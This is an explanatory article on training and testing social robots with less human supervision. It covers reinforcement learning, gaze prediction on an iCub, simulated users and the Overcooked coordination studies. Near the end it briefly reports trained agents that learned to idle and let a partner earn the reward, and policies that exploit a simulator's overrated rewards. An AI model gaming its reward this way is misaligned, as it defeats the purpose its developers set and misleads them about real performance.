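# Training social robots with less human oversight, and what could replace it

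## What does a human do when a social robot is trained?

A social robot is a robot whose task is to interact with people through speech, gaze, gesture, expression or movement near them. Akalin and Loutfi (2020), in their survey *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, require that it have a physical body and be able to communicate with humans. Shops use Pepper, a humanoid, as a sales assistant, and therapists use Paro with dementia patients, according to the University of Surrey press release *Robots learning without us?* (2025). Social robots also commonly work at reception desks. Charlie, a talking robot head at the UK National Robotarium, registers visitors, helps them print a badge and gives directions (*Come Closer*, 2023). The Dubai organisations studied in *Stakeholder perspectives on designing socially acceptable social robots and robot avatars* (2025) used Pepper,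 Temi and other robots to inform, guide, entertain and check in customers, for periods ranging from two days to more than seven years.

A wheeled reception robot of this sort, for example, has to learn when to approach a visitor. Someone who stands in the lobby and looks around probably wants help. A courier with both arms full does not, and neither does a woman who has stopped near the desk to finish a phone call. The robot startles people if it approaches too early, but if it waits too long, they go and find a human.

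### How the robot learns

A policy is the learned rule that turns what the robot senses into what it does. Here it takes in camera images and distances and outputs "wait", "look", "greet" or "approach". Engineers could instead write rules by hand, but Akalin and Loutfi point out that this is laborious and that complex interactions are hard to capture in rules.

In learning from demonstrations, people supply examples instead. An operator might drive the robot around the lobby by remote control for several weeks, and training then fits a policy that reproduces the operator's choices. The drawback is that the method needs a large number of demonstrations, according to Changliu Liu, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, in *Robot, Teach Thyself!* in Communications of the ACM.

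Reinforcement learning (RL) replaces the examples with trial and error. The robot tries an action, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards actions that earn more reward. The goal is to increase the sum of present and later rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The robot must also explore by sometimes taking a random action to find out what happens.

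Much of this practice can take place in simulation, a software copy of the robot and its surroundings that runs faster than real time and in which a collision does no damage. A policy trained in a simulator usually needs further tuning on the real robot. The difference between simulation and reality is greater for social robots because the simulator has to include people, and Akalin and Loutfi count human behaviour among the hardest things to model.

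Software can do some of the judging too. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text, so a developer can show it a clip from the lobby and ask whether the robot interrupted anyone. Researchers often measure how well a model judges clips by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Suppose a program gives three good approaches the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two bad ones 0.6 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a good approach with a bad one, and the good one scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average. AUROC measures only the ranking, so somebody still has to decide which score counts as a pass.

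In an experiment similar to the reception example, Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues (2017) had a Pepper robot learn when to greet people in a cafeteria, a department reception and several common rooms. *Robot gains Social Intelligence through Multimodal Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the setup. The robot could wait, look at a person, wave or offer its hand. A touch sensor under a woollen glove supplied the reward, which was +1 when somebody shook the hand, −0.1 when nobody did, and 0 for the other three actions. Waving could still gain value by leading to a handshake a few steps later, because the discount factor γ was 0.99. The robot spent about four hours a day among people for 14 days, took 13,938 steps, and updated its policy while it rested. The schedule in the paper lowers the share of random actions from 100% to 10% over 28,000 steps. Pepper completed about half of those, so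 more than half of its choices were still random on the last day.

### Teaching, checking and stopping

A person who watches a robot learn does three separate jobs. They teach the robot by supplying the demonstrations or the reward, check whether the behaviour it learned is any good, and stop it in the moment to prevent harm.

Akalin and Loutfi list many ways to teach a robot by reward. Trainers have given rewards by pressing buttons, touching the robot's sensors or clicking on a screen. In other studies, the robot got its reward from people's smiles, frowns or signs of discomfort. Human teachers give less feedback as they get bored or tired, and they praise more than they punish. In Qureshi and colleagues' experiment, passers-by taught the robot by either shaking its outstretched hand or not.

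The sensor registered handshakes but could not measure whether the robot behaved appropriately. To check this, the researchers collected 4,480 new images and showed three volunteers short sequences together with the action the robot had chosen. By majority vote, the volunteers judged the robot's choice right 95.3% of the time.

A human may also need to stop the robot. Most social robots in Akalin and Loutfi's survey learned in laboratories where researchers stood ready to step in, which the two suggest is why safety during learning had received little attention. In a lobby, stopping a robot safely takes more than pressing a red button. *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* (Liang, Babel and colleagues, 2026) mentions robots whose abrupt halts startled passers-by into dodging.

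One person often does everything at once. In *Q-OIL* (2026), a study of robot-arm training, a supervisor watches the arm, takes over with a hand controller when it gets stuck or seems likely to fail, and rearranges the objects before every new attempt. In a single takeover, the supervisor judges that the arm is going wrong (checking), can prevent a collision (stopping), and adds an example of what to do instead to the training data (teaching).

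The jobs usually occur together, so a method that automates one of them can look as if it had removed the human. The clearest recent examples involve robot arms. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a person recorded a single demonstration of a task such as plugging in a USB stick. During training, software compared the arm's position with the recorded path. When the arm strayed by more than 2 cm, the software generally steered it back to within 5 mm of the path, and when the arm got stuck, the software replayed part of the recording. This automated most of the teaching and some of the stopping, but people still marked each attempt as a success or failure and chose the distances and recovery points.

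Such automation may not work as well on other tasks. Liu and colleagues reached 50 successes out of 50 on each of their six tasks. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran the same method on five tasks of their own, and a human had to control the arm for 14.29% of training steps on average, and for about a third when the task was folding a towel.

Lin and colleagues' own system chooses between the learning policy, a correction towards a recorded path and a task-specific program. It cut the share of steps under human control to 0.77%, compared with 54.03% for a standard method with a human operator. Some form of assistance, nearly all of it software, still controlled the arm for 56.04% of steps. People could also take over for safety, and did so mainly early on, when the untrained policy could enter unsafe states. The 0.77% doesn't include time spent on standby, though someone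 who has to be ready to take over at any moment is still working.

Even this much automation would be harder to achieve for the reception robot. Software can measure how many centimetres a gripper has strayed from its recorded path, but it has no similar reference for judging an interaction in which a visitor frowns and turns away.

### From constant watching to none

The amount of human monitoring can vary, even within one training run. In *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026), human interventions made up roughly 15–20% of the collected steps early in training and 0–3% near the end. The table shows who would do each job for the reception robot under four arrangements.

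| Arrangement | Teaching | Checking | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant monitoring | A supervisor in the lobby gives corrections or reward | The supervisor judges every approach | The supervisor, with a hand on the controls |
| Monitoring on request | Software, until it calls a person for a correction | Software screens the approaches; a person judges those it flags | Software slows or halts the robot and calls a person |
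| Spot checks | A sensor or program supplies the reward | A person judges a sample of recordings | Software and speed limits |
| No monitoring | A sensor or program supplies the reward | An automated score | Software and speed limits, or the visitor who steps aside |

Monitoring on request depends on software that recognises trouble. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier method, ThriftyDAgger, that bases the handover on novelty and risk. A robot that crowds a shy visitor in a familiar lobby might register as neither novel nor risky. Spot checks let a person correct the policy, but too late to protect the visitors in the recordings. At the lowest level of human involvement, Carnegie Mellon University's *Innovative framework drives autonomous learning and task mastery* reports robots that improved on their own and reached an average success rate of 80%. Those experiments took place in a controlled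 environment, and work with little supervision elsewhere is still a hope for the future.

It also matters when people watch the robot. Its policy changes during training but stays fixed during testing before release, while people or programs measure it. For example, in *Learning Socially Appropriate Robot Approaching Behavior Toward Groups using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a Pepper with a learned policy approached pairs of people. Participants rated it more polite, less rude and more sociable than a Pepper using a rival method, but no more humanlike. Liang and colleagues want repeated tests in the laboratory and on site. After release, the robot meets people who never agreed to take part in a test.

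These stages can overlap. Qureshi and colleagues trained their robot in public rooms, with whoever was there. The museum guide in *Learning on the Job* (2022) uses visitors' engagement as its reward and keeps learning while it gives tours, so its policy may have changed since any test done before the tours began.

### Why developers want less monitoring

The most obvious reason to reduce human oversight is cost. Liu and colleagues list high labour costs per training hour, fatigue and inconsistent response times, and conclude that constant human presence becomes impractical as tasks grow longer and more complex.

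RL multiplies those hours because it needs so many trials. Lin and colleagues' arm took between 18,000 and 82,000 steps per task, or 29 to 131 minutes of effective training at about ten steps a second. According to Communications of the ACM, training a single robot action takes dozens or even hundreds of hours. Pepper's 13,938 steps took some 56 hours, or about 250 steps an hour. The step counts are not directly comparable, because a step was a whole gesture for Pepper and a tenth of a second of movement for the arm. But the arm can try the same socket again at once, while a reception robot and its supervisor have to wait for the next visitor.

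Developers also want results that others can reproduce. Liang and colleagues, who have 42 years of combined experience working in public spaces, report that every site is unique, encounters are largely unrestricted and no standard practice exists. If two laboratories trained the same reception robot in different lobbies, both the visitors and the supervisors would differ, and the laboratories would struggle to tell which had caused any difference in the results. An automated check applies the same rule each time, although that rule may be wrong.

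Supervision also affects the privacy of the people around the robot. *When to Say "Hi"* (Schiffmann, Struth and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot information point at the Deutsches Museum Bonn that recorded video and audio. Visitors had to press a red buzzer to consent before entering its area, and the robot stayed idle until they did. The researchers note that this requirement can change how a conversation opens, which was what they were studying. Privacy is harder to protect in a home, where a remote supervisor would see the family, its guests and its quarrels, and the guests may never have consented. Replacing the supervisor with software helps only in part, because the cameras would still be recording.

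### The people who remain

People choose the data, the reward and the pass mark even when nobody stands beside the robot during training. Developers sometimes call such training "unsupervised" or "autonomous".

Schiffmann and colleagues' system learned from recordings when a robot should wait, speak first or listen for the visitor's greeting, with no trial and error and no trainer in the room. But the researchers had chosen the 201 interactions, leaving out groups and anyone not fully visible to the front camera. They had then watched the videos and given each of the 26,675 frames one of these three labels. "Speak", for example, meant that the visitor was not going to start the conversation and stood close enough, in the researchers' judgment.

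Whoever writes a reward also builds in an opinion about how the robot should behave. Suppose that a successful handshake has a reward of 1, a failed one has a penalty of c, and every other action has a reward of 0. If the chance of success is p and the robot looks only one step ahead, offering a hand has an average reward of p − c(1 − p), so it is the better choice whenever p is greater than c/(1 + c). With c = 0, any chance of success is enough. With c = 0.1, the chance must be above about 9%, and with c = 1, above 50%. Qureshi and colleagues trained five versions with penalties between 0 and 1 and saw the same pattern. Without a penalty, Pepper always tried for a handshake, and at the highest penalty it was reluctant to offer one. The version with a penalty of 0.1 did best with the human evaluators, and people had to look at the results to find out which penalty was tolerable.

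The pass mark is the easiest of the three to overlook. On recordings of 22 visitors it had not trained on, Schiffmann and colleagues' complete timing system chose the same label as the researchers for 73.6% of frames. They leave it to later studies to test whether visitors experience the greeting as natural. A museum that wanted to install the system would have to decide whether that level of agreement is good enough.

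## Can a social robot be tested without people present?

Schiffmann and colleagues checked the timing of their robot's greetings against recordings, so they needed no visitors in the building. Developers can reuse the same recordings to repeat this kind of test whenever they change the robot.

Researchers usually test social robots in human-robot interaction (HRI) studies, where they record how people behave with a robot or ask them for ratings. Such studies take a lot of time, some trials fail, and another laboratory cannot easily repeat them. Simulators avoid these problems, but Abawi and Fu (2025), in *HRI-Free*, point out that simulators are generally not realistic enough to reproduce social cues such as a facial expression or a glance. The researchers therefore kept a real robot and replaced the people with videos. They put an iCub, a humanoid robot with cameras in its movable eyes and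 microphones on its ears, in front of a monitor and measured how well its software predicted where a particular person would look.

### Predicting one person's gaze

A reception robot has to look at the right thing. If two visitors are talking at the desk, it should probably watch the speaker and glance at the other visitor when they start to laugh. Human eyes move in jumps, resting on one point for roughly 100 to 500 milliseconds before moving to the next. Each rest is called a fixation, and the sequence of fixations is called a scanpath.

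A saliency model predicts where a group of viewers will look and maps the result, with the brightest point where most of them would look. The map is a poor guide for a robot's gaze because the brightest point can jump in ways that no single viewer's gaze would. *Unified Dynamic Scanpath Predictors Outperform Individually Trained Neural Models* (Abawi, Fu and Wermter, 2024) adapts a saliency model to predict one person's scanpath instead.

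The adapted model combines four kinds of map. The first uses the picture and sound to mark what would attract most viewers. Two more represent the facial expressions and gaze directions of the people on screen. The last is the fixation history, which marks each place the observer has just looked with a blurred dot. The model uses these maps to produce a priority map, which is brightest where that observer will probably look next.

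The model imitates the gaze of the observer whose fixation history it receives, so it can produce different maps for the same clip. A single model can therefore imitate all the observers. Abawi and colleagues also trained a separate model for each observer, and the shared model did as well or better overall.

The training data came from two collections of conversational videos, MVVA and FindWho, for which eye trackers had recorded the gaze of a few dozen viewers each. MVVA has 300 videos, of which 210 were used for training and 60 for the final test. FindWho is smaller, with 46 videos used for training and 19 for the test. Each viewer had watched every video in a collection, so the training and test data include gaze recordings from the same people. The scores therefore measure how well the model performs on new videos, but not with new viewers.

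### What the iCub did

The robot sat 30 to 35 cm from the monitor, with headphones over its microphones. The monitor played one second of video and paused. During that second, the camera in the robot's left eye took ten pictures and the microphones recorded the sound. The software then detected the social cues, added the fixation history of one observer and predicted that observer's priority map. It converted the brightest point of the map into angles, and the robot turned its gaze there. For FindWho, the robot moved only its eyes, because the human viewers had kept their heads still, and for MVVA it moved its head as well. The monitor then played the next second of video.

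To score the prediction, the researchers had to compare it with the observer's recorded gaze, but the two used different coordinates. The recording gives positions on the screen, while the robot's map covers whatever its camera sees, and the camera moves with the robot's eye. The researchers therefore used a simulator, in which a virtual iCub copied the real one's movements in front of a virtual monitor that displayed the recorded gaze map instead of the video. The view from the virtual robot's left eye was then the correct answer, seen from the same angle as the prediction. The simulator included no simulated people and was used only to convert the recorded gaze to the robot's view.

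The robot watched every test video once for each observer, which made 1,980 viewings for MVVA's 33 usable observers and 741 for FindWho's 39. The MVVA viewings took about 42 hours and the FindWho viewings about 13, or a little over a minute per viewing, although the videos last only 10 to 30 seconds. At that speed the robot could not keep up with a live visitor at a reception desk, so the experiment could not show whether it looks at the right place in time.

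At each step, the model received a human observer's recorded fixations up to that moment and was scored on how well it predicted where the same observer looked next. The model works at ten frames a second, so if a fixation lasts 300 milliseconds, the eyes stay where they were in two out of three steps. A program that simply repeats the last fixation might therefore score quite well. Abawi and colleagues compared their models only with one another, so we can't tell from their scores how much better the model is than such a program.

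### How to score a gaze map

The experiment used two scores. Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) measures how far the map's value at the point where the observer really looked lies above the map's average, in standard deviations:

NSS = (value at the fixation − mean of the map) / standard deviation of the map

Suppose the map has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and its value at the fixation is 0.45. The NSS is then (0.45 − 0.2) / 0.1 = 2.5. A score of 0 means the map's value at the fixation equals its mean, and a negative score means the value is below the mean. With several fixations, the NSS is the average of their individual scores.

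The other score, AUC-Judd, applies AUROC to pixels. The pixel where the observer looked counts as a success, and all the other pixels count as failures. The score is high if the map gives the fixated pixel a higher value than nearly all the others.

An error can affect one score much more than the other. Suppose the model above also lights up a blank wall that covers a fifth of the picture, giving it values just below 0.45. This raises the mean to about 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.13, so the NSS falls from 2.5 to about 1.5. AUC-Judd hardly changes, because the wall is still darker than the correct point. A robot that always looks at the brightest point would behave as before.

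### What the correlations mean

The researchers obtained each score twice, once by feeding the video files directly into the model, which they call streaming, and once by playing the videos to the model through the robot's camera and microphones. They then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores across observers.

| | MVVA | FindWho |
|---|---|---|
| Observers | 33 | 39 |
| Test videos | 60 | 19 |
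| Robot running time | about 42 hours | about 13 hours |
| Average NSS, streamed | 1.283 | 2.035 |
| Average NSS, through the robot | 1.050 | 1.664 |
| Correlation of NSS | 0.76 | 0.498 |
| Average AUC-Judd, streamed | 0.960 | 0.976 |
| Average AUC-Judd, through the robot | 0.925 | 0.955 |
| Correlation of AUC-Judd | 0.48 | 0.165 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that an observer's score through the robot can be calculated exactly from the streamed score with a straight-line formula, and 0 would mean that the two scores have no linear relation. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation that the line accounts for. For NSS, this share is about 58% in MVVA and 25% in FindWho. For AUC-Judd, it is about 23% in MVVA and 3% in FindWho.

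In MVVA, the observer whose gaze was easiest to predict from the video files (NSS 1.683) was also the easiest to predict through the robot (1.525), and the hardest observer to predict was also the same in both tests (0.956 and 0.725). The rankings were less consistent in FindWho, where the easiest observer scored 2.698 in the streamed test but only 1.563 through the robot, below the robot's average for that collection.

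Abawi and Fu describe the correlations for both collections as strong, but only one of the four, the 0.76, is. The 0.165 may look worse than it is, because all the streamed AUC-Judd scores for FindWho lie between 0.947 and 0.989. When people's scores are so close together, a little camera noise is enough to change their order.

Even a perfect correlation would not show that the robot performs well, because the correlation would be exactly 1 if the camera halved every score. The averages are more informative. Watching through the robot's camera lowered the average NSS by about 18% in both collections, so the weaker correlation in FindWho does not reflect a larger average loss. The model still worked with a worse picture, reflections and room noise, which is useful to know before the robot leaves the laboratory.

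But watching a monitor is still much easier for a robot than watching a lobby. The screen is flat and stays at a fixed distance, and everything the robot needs to notice happens on it. The test includes nothing like a visitor calling out from behind the robot.

### Without the true history

A larger problem is that a reception robot would not have the true fixation history, because there is no human observer in the lobby whose eyes it could follow. It would have to use its own earlier predictions instead. Abawi and colleagues tried this with the streamed videos. After four further steps, or 0.4 seconds of video, the NSS had fallen by 13% for MVVA (from 1.283 to 1.116) and by 52% for FindWho (from 2.035 to 0.969). Small errors accumulate because every wrong prediction becomes part of the next input. The researchers concede that a model that needs the true history is unusable for most applications.

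The iCub never ran this way. All its results come from predictions one step ahead, with the history corrected each time. The claim in *HRI-Free* that the model is practical for real settings therefore goes beyond what the experiment showed.

However, a falling score does not necessarily mean the gaze is bad, because a person who watches a video twice will not look at the same points in the same order. If the model's gaze drifts from observer 12's recorded path, it may be following another path that observer 12 could equally well have taken, or it may be on something irrelevant, such as a lamp. NSS would be low in both cases. Recording each viewer twice and measuring how well the first viewing predicts the second would be one way to find a realistic score.

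Comparing patterns of errors depends less on a single correct answer. In an earlier experiment with the iCub, the robot and human participants watched three masked avatars on a screen. One avatar looked left, right or straight ahead while a short speech sound came from one of the three positions. People pressed a key to show where the sound came from, and the direction the robot looked counted as its answer. People were much more accurate, but both they and the robot did better when the avatar's gaze matched the sound than when the two conflicted. In this respect, the robot's errors resembled human ones.

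### Testing is not training

The model had already learned from human gaze before the iCub watched any test videos, and it did not change during the 55 hours, so the experiment did not train a robot. It therefore doesn't support the statement in the University of Surrey's press release that humans "no longer have exclusive control over training social robots". The next paragraph of the release correctly describes the method as a way for researchers to test robots without human participants.

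A person does three jobs when a robot learns: teaching it, checking what it learned, and stopping it or protecting people when necessary. In this study, people still did the teaching, with 72 of them supplying the eye movements, but part of the checking was automated. Nobody had to stop the robot or protect anyone from it, because it only moved its head and eyes in front of a screen.

According to the release, the researchers also showed that humanoid robots can mimic human eye movements. But the scores compare the predicted map with the recorded one and do not measure movement. An iCub that moved its eyes slowly across the screen could receive the same score as one that moved them as quickly as a person, if the map were the same.

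### From a good score to good gaze

Abawi accepts that judging whether a robot's gaze is humanlike or natural still requires a human-robot interaction study. He thinks the automated test should come first, so that researchers recruit people only for models that already work on a physical robot. Abawi and Fu likewise claim savings only in the early stages of study design.

This is a sensible first filter. If a model loses track of faces as soon as it has to rely on a real camera, researchers do not need to invite 40 people to confirm it. Choosing between two models that both work is harder, because the score would have to agree with people's preferences. Nobody rated the robot's gaze in the iCub experiment, so it provides no evidence of such agreement. To test for it, researchers could run half a dozen gaze models through the automated test, have participants rate the same models, and compare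 the two rankings.

Gaze in a live interaction would probably differ from the recorded gaze, because the recorded viewers had no task and nobody in the video could look back at them. Abawi and colleagues cite a finding that observers look at faces 79% of the time in social interaction. Looking at a face on a screen bothers nobody. At a reception desk, gaze is also a signal to the visitor, who might be uncomfortable if a robot watched their face for as long as a film viewer does. The recordings show what information viewers wanted from a scene, but not how their gaze would affect another person.

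HRI studies can measure this effect. In one that also used the iCub, two people played a cooperative game in which one guided the other. When the robot made eye contact with the guide at the start, people judged it to be more intelligent. When it showed a happy expression before the game, they also finished faster, and a gaze map could not have predicted by how much.

Researchers also cannot assume that a robot's gaze affects people the way a human's does. Manzi, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Preschoolers attribute preferences in response to human but not robot gaze*, found that young children infer what somebody likes from a human's gaze but not from a robot's. If this holds for other kinds of inference, a robot with a perfect test score could look at the right toy at the right moment and a child would still not draw the intended conclusion.

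### Later work on recorded gaze

No other laboratory appears to have repeated the iCub experiment, and newer studies of robot gaze address different parts of the problem. *Human-Like Gaze Behavior in Social Robots* (Vahedi, Memari and colleagues, 2026) uses deep learning to model responses to non-human stimuli as well as to people. The model the iCub ran does not cover non-human stimuli because it relies on visible faces.

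*Eye, Robot* (2026), from Columbia University's Creative Machines Lab, focuses on the robot's movement. A vision-language model picks the person or object to look at, a second program keeps the robot's gaze on it, and a third generates blinks and coordinated eye and neck motion. The motion generator learned from recordings of people, converted to the robot's 11 joints. In a two-second test, every competing controller received the correct target, and the score was the average squared difference between the robot's joint positions and the recorded ones. One version of the new system had the lowest overall error across seven joints.

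This test and the iCub experiment each cover what the other left out. *HRI-Free* scored where the robot should look but not how it got there, while *Eye, Robot* scored only how the robot moved once it knew where to look. A robot could pass both tests and still choose its targets badly when it had to choose and move at the same time.

Developers can also use recorded gaze to compare models that were not built to predict it. *Which AI Sees Like Us?* (2025) measured how closely the attention of several general-purpose AI models matched that of people. LLaVA came closest when it judged each scene without memory of earlier ones. Giving the models a short-term memory helped only DeepSeek and made others worse. In Abawi and colleagues' model, by contrast, the record of earlier fixations made individual predictions possible. More context evidently helps only if a model can use it, and developers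 can check this quickly with a set of recordings.

### When the recorded person cannot react

Robots that drive around can be tested the same way. *SocNavBench* tests navigation programs in a simulator with realistic images and scenarios based on the recorded movements of real pedestrians. Researchers had usually built a new experiment for each new method, which made it hard to tell which method was better. *SocNavBench* lets them compare methods by testing every program in the same scenarios with the same measures.

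A replayed pedestrian follows the recorded path whatever the robot does. This hardly matters for gaze at a monitor, but it is a drawback when testing a robot that moves among people. Suppose the reception robot rolls towards a visitor who walked straight to the desk on the day of the recording. She will do the same in the replay, although in the lobby she might slow down, step aside or turn round and leave, so developers can't learn from the replay how she would react.

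Testing a robot against a recording of a visitor can make the robot look worse or better than it is. A robot that blocks the visitor's way may be marked as colliding with her when a real person would have walked around it. A robot that crowds her without touching her may pass, because the recorded visitor cannot flinch. Measuring minimum distance would catch some of this crowding, but somebody has to choose the acceptable distance, and the recording gives no evidence of how the visitor would have felt about it.

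Recordings are therefore better suited to testing what a robot perceives and predicts than to testing how it behaves towards people. Developers can use them to check whether the reception robot recognises that a woman is on the phone, or predicts that a courier is about to turn left. To test what happens after the robot says "Can I help you?", they need a person or a simulated user, a program that plays the part of a person, to answer.

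## Can simulated people replace real ones in training?

Unlike a recorded visitor, a simulated user can respond to what the robot has just said or done, for example by making a request, pointing or stepping back. The policy then chooses the robot's next action, and the exchange continues until the task ends or the turns run out. RL repeats this thousands of times and treats the simulated user as part of the environment, so the policy adapts to the simulated user's habits much as it would to the layout of a room.

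### How to build a simulated user

The simplest way to simulate a user is to write rules by hand, such as "if the robot asks which cup, name a colour". Developers can read and correct these rules, but the simulated user will only do what the developers anticipated.

They can also fit a model to recordings of people. In behaviour cloning, a neural network learns to predict what a person did next in each recorded situation. It can pick up habits that nobody would have written down as a rule, but its predictions become unreliable in situations missing from the recordings.

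A language model can simulate a person without recordings of the task. The developer describes the person and a situation, and the model writes what that person says and does. Other software then has to turn the text into positions, glances and pauses.

Training robots without recordings of real people is most attractive in homes. *When to Personalize Household Object Search* (2026) uses simulated residents to help service robots predict where people leave things, because tracking real residents over a long period is invasive and hard to scale.

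### A home robot that learned from a simulated user

In *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Robots Collaborating with Humans*, Mehri Shervedani, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a robot to help someone find an object. They had recordings of nursing students doing this for older people. The older people asked for something, then answered the students' questions or pointed.

A companion paper, *An End-to-End Human Simulator for Task-Oriented Multimodal Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023), describes a simulated user built from the recordings. For the type of object, its location and the exact item, the software tracks whether the older person believes the helper doesn't know, has it right or has it wrong. A small neural network uses these beliefs and the latest moves to predict the older person's next action and the kind of remark that goes with it. The simulator works entirely with labels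 such as "give location" or "reply no", so the simulated user has no voice or face.

The people in the recordings rarely misunderstood each other, but a robot that is still learning often makes mistakes. The researchers therefore altered copies of real exchanges. In one, an older person asks for a bowl. The researchers replaced the helper's sensible reply with "What do you need?" and had the older person ask again. These changes increased the data from 693 examples to 1,932, so almost two thirds of the examples contain something the researchers made up. The simulated user responds to these mistakes by patiently repeating the information, whereas a real person might raise their voice or give up.

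On 201 test examples, the network's overall accuracy was 70.85%. It predicted the action correctly in 77.89% of cases and the beliefs in 89.44%. Some of the errors were harmless because an utterance such as "No, get me a bowl" is both a refusal and an instruction.

The researchers first trained the robot's policy to imitate the nursing students, stopped this warm-up early, and then trained the policy with RL against the simulated user. The robot received −1 for every move, +2 for finding the object within the limit of 20 turns, and −2 for failing. It received −50 for asking about something the user had not yet mentioned, such as "Did you say inside the cabinet?" before a location had come up. To prepare the robot for mishearing, the software corrupted a quarter of its correct interpretations. The reward did not measure politeness, so a brusque robot could have earned as much as a polite one.

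The researchers then put the policy on Baxter, a robot with arms and a display screen, and recruited 12 healthy adults for 75 trials. Participants chose a coloured cup or ball and guided the robot between a drawer, a shelf and a cabinet until it found the object. The robot succeeded in fewer than 15 turns in 96% of trials, with an average of 6.3 turns. Participants rated their comfort at 5.89 out of 7 and the overall experience at 4.25 out of 5.

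Of the robot's 469 responses, 46 made no sense given what the participant had said and done. The policy caused only seven of these. The others followed either a confusing move by the participant or an error in recognising speech, intent or gestures.

A policy trained on a simulated user therefore worked with real people. It is less clear how much RL improved the robot. Mehri Shervedani and colleagues also ran the new participants' recorded moves through the group's earlier system, which used hand-written rules.

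| | Policy learned by RL | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, each with its own participants | 96% | 85.7% |
| Average moves per trial, each with its own participants | 12.6 | 15.6 |
| Senseless responses to the new participants' moves | 9.8% | 10.23% |
| Serious speech recognition errors on those moves | 6.4% | 17.34% |
| Correct responses when the input was valid | 97.47% | 96.92% |

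The two systems chose almost equally well once they had valid input. The new system was much better at recognising speech because it used a dictionary of similar-sounding words, and a recalibrated camera roughly halved the errors in recognising gestures. RL mainly saved the researchers from writing the rules, which is an advantage if they want to add more tasks.

The study also leaves out the people the robot is for. The simulated user imitated older people who needed help, but the 12 participants were healthy adults, and a group that small can't include many unusual people.

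### The cooking game

Researchers have studied the difference between simulated and real partners most thoroughly in a video game. Carroll, Shah and colleagues built a simple version of *Overcooked* for their 2019 paper, *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two players share a kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Both receive the same reward.

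The researchers trained one software player with copies of itself, which is called self-play, and another within a small population of software players. A third practised with a model cloned from recordings of people playing about 16 games in each of five kitchens. The researchers used half of the recordings for this model and the other half to build a separate human model for testing.

Sixty people recruited online then played all five kitchens, each person paired with one type of software partner. The partner trained with the human model scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about the same as the better of those two in the remaining kitchens. Overall, the type of partner had a significant effect on the score (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < 0.01), and the human-model partner scored higher than both the self-play partner (p = 0.01) and the population-trained one (p < 0.01).

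Self-play had trained the software to work with a partner who went round a ring-shaped kitchen in one particular direction for each part of the task. People sometimes went the other way, and collided with the software until they gave way.

The differences between the partners were smaller with real people than with the simulated test partner. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work with an awkward partner, which the simulated one could not do. The score counts only soup, so it does not measure the effort of adapting. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), the 73 participants also rated after each game whether the software had frustrated them or frequently got in their way.

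The choice of data also matters. Before fitting the human models, Carroll and colleagues discarded games that scored below roughly what one person could score alone. After the study with people, they removed another 41 games that ended early or in which people mostly watched the software or blocked its path, apparently to see what it would do. With those games included, the advantage over self-play was no longer significant (p = 0.06). Excluding them is defensible in a study of cooperation, but many people will test a reception robot in the same way.

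### Variety instead of human data

Carroll and colleagues also considered whether the human model helped only because its erratic behavior led the software into more situations, rather than because it resembled a person. They thought this unlikely, but later work has given it more support.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained 32 self-play partners independently and saved each one at the start, halfway to its final score and at the end. This produced beginners, average players and experts with different habits. A new player that practised with all of them scored higher with 114 real people than one trained with a model of human play, and people preferred it. Including the unfinished partners in practice more than doubled the new player's deliveries per game with a test partner cloned from human games, from 4.7 to 10.6.

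In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) attribute most failures with new partners in the original Overcooked game to situations that training had not covered, and conclude that the game is a poor test of coordination. In their new version, covering every situation was not enough, and players had to work out a shared way of doing things during the game.

Real players also differ in their habits. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) found that people followed several conventions, and that the one learned by ordinary self-play worked well in only half of the situations where the convention mattered. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), software trained with varied partners still generally scored lower with the study's 40 human players than with other software. The paper attributes this to differences in the players' experience.

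The two approaches can be combined. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) first trains a model of possible partners on simulated players, then adjusts it with a small amount of human data. This could suit social robots, for which recordings are scarce. But the paper uses a kitchen game with six possible actions, where success can be measured by counting soups. It is much harder to simulate the range of things people do in a lobby, or to measure whether a robot is polite.

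### Why the policy fits the simulator's mistakes

A policy's average reward in simulation is its average reward with real people plus an error, positive or negative. Training selects for the highest simulated reward, so it favours policies that the simulator overrates. Suppose two greetings each please 70% of real visitors, but the simulator predicts 65% for one and 80% for the other. Training selects the second, and the developer expects it to please 80% of real visitors. The more candidates there are, the more the simulator is likely to overrate the one selected.

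In the cooking game, software that practised with a competent human model from the start often learned to do very little and let the model earn the reward. Carroll and colleagues avoided this in most kitchens by starting with self-play and introducing the human model gradually.

Leaving out a kind of person can do as much damage. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 people who enter the lobby want help. Of those 300, 270 look at the robot, while 30 avoid eye contact and linger near the desk. Another 10 people linger without looking because they are waiting for a friend. The robot earns +1 for approaching somebody who wants help, −1 for approaching somebody who doesn't, and 0 for waiting.

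In the real lobby, approaching the people who linger without looking would earn (30 − 10)/40 = +0.5 on average. But suppose the developer assumes that everyone who wants help looks at the robot. The only simulated visitors who linger without looking are the 10 waiting for friends, and approaching them always earns −1. The robot tries approaching them during exploration, loses reward and learns to leave such people alone.

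When tested in the same simulator, the robot serves all 300 people. In the lobby, it serves 270 out of 300 and misses all 30 who avoid eye contact. More simulated practice would only strengthen its tendency to ignore them. Testing it on new simulated visitors would not reveal the problem either, if they were built on the same assumption about eye contact.

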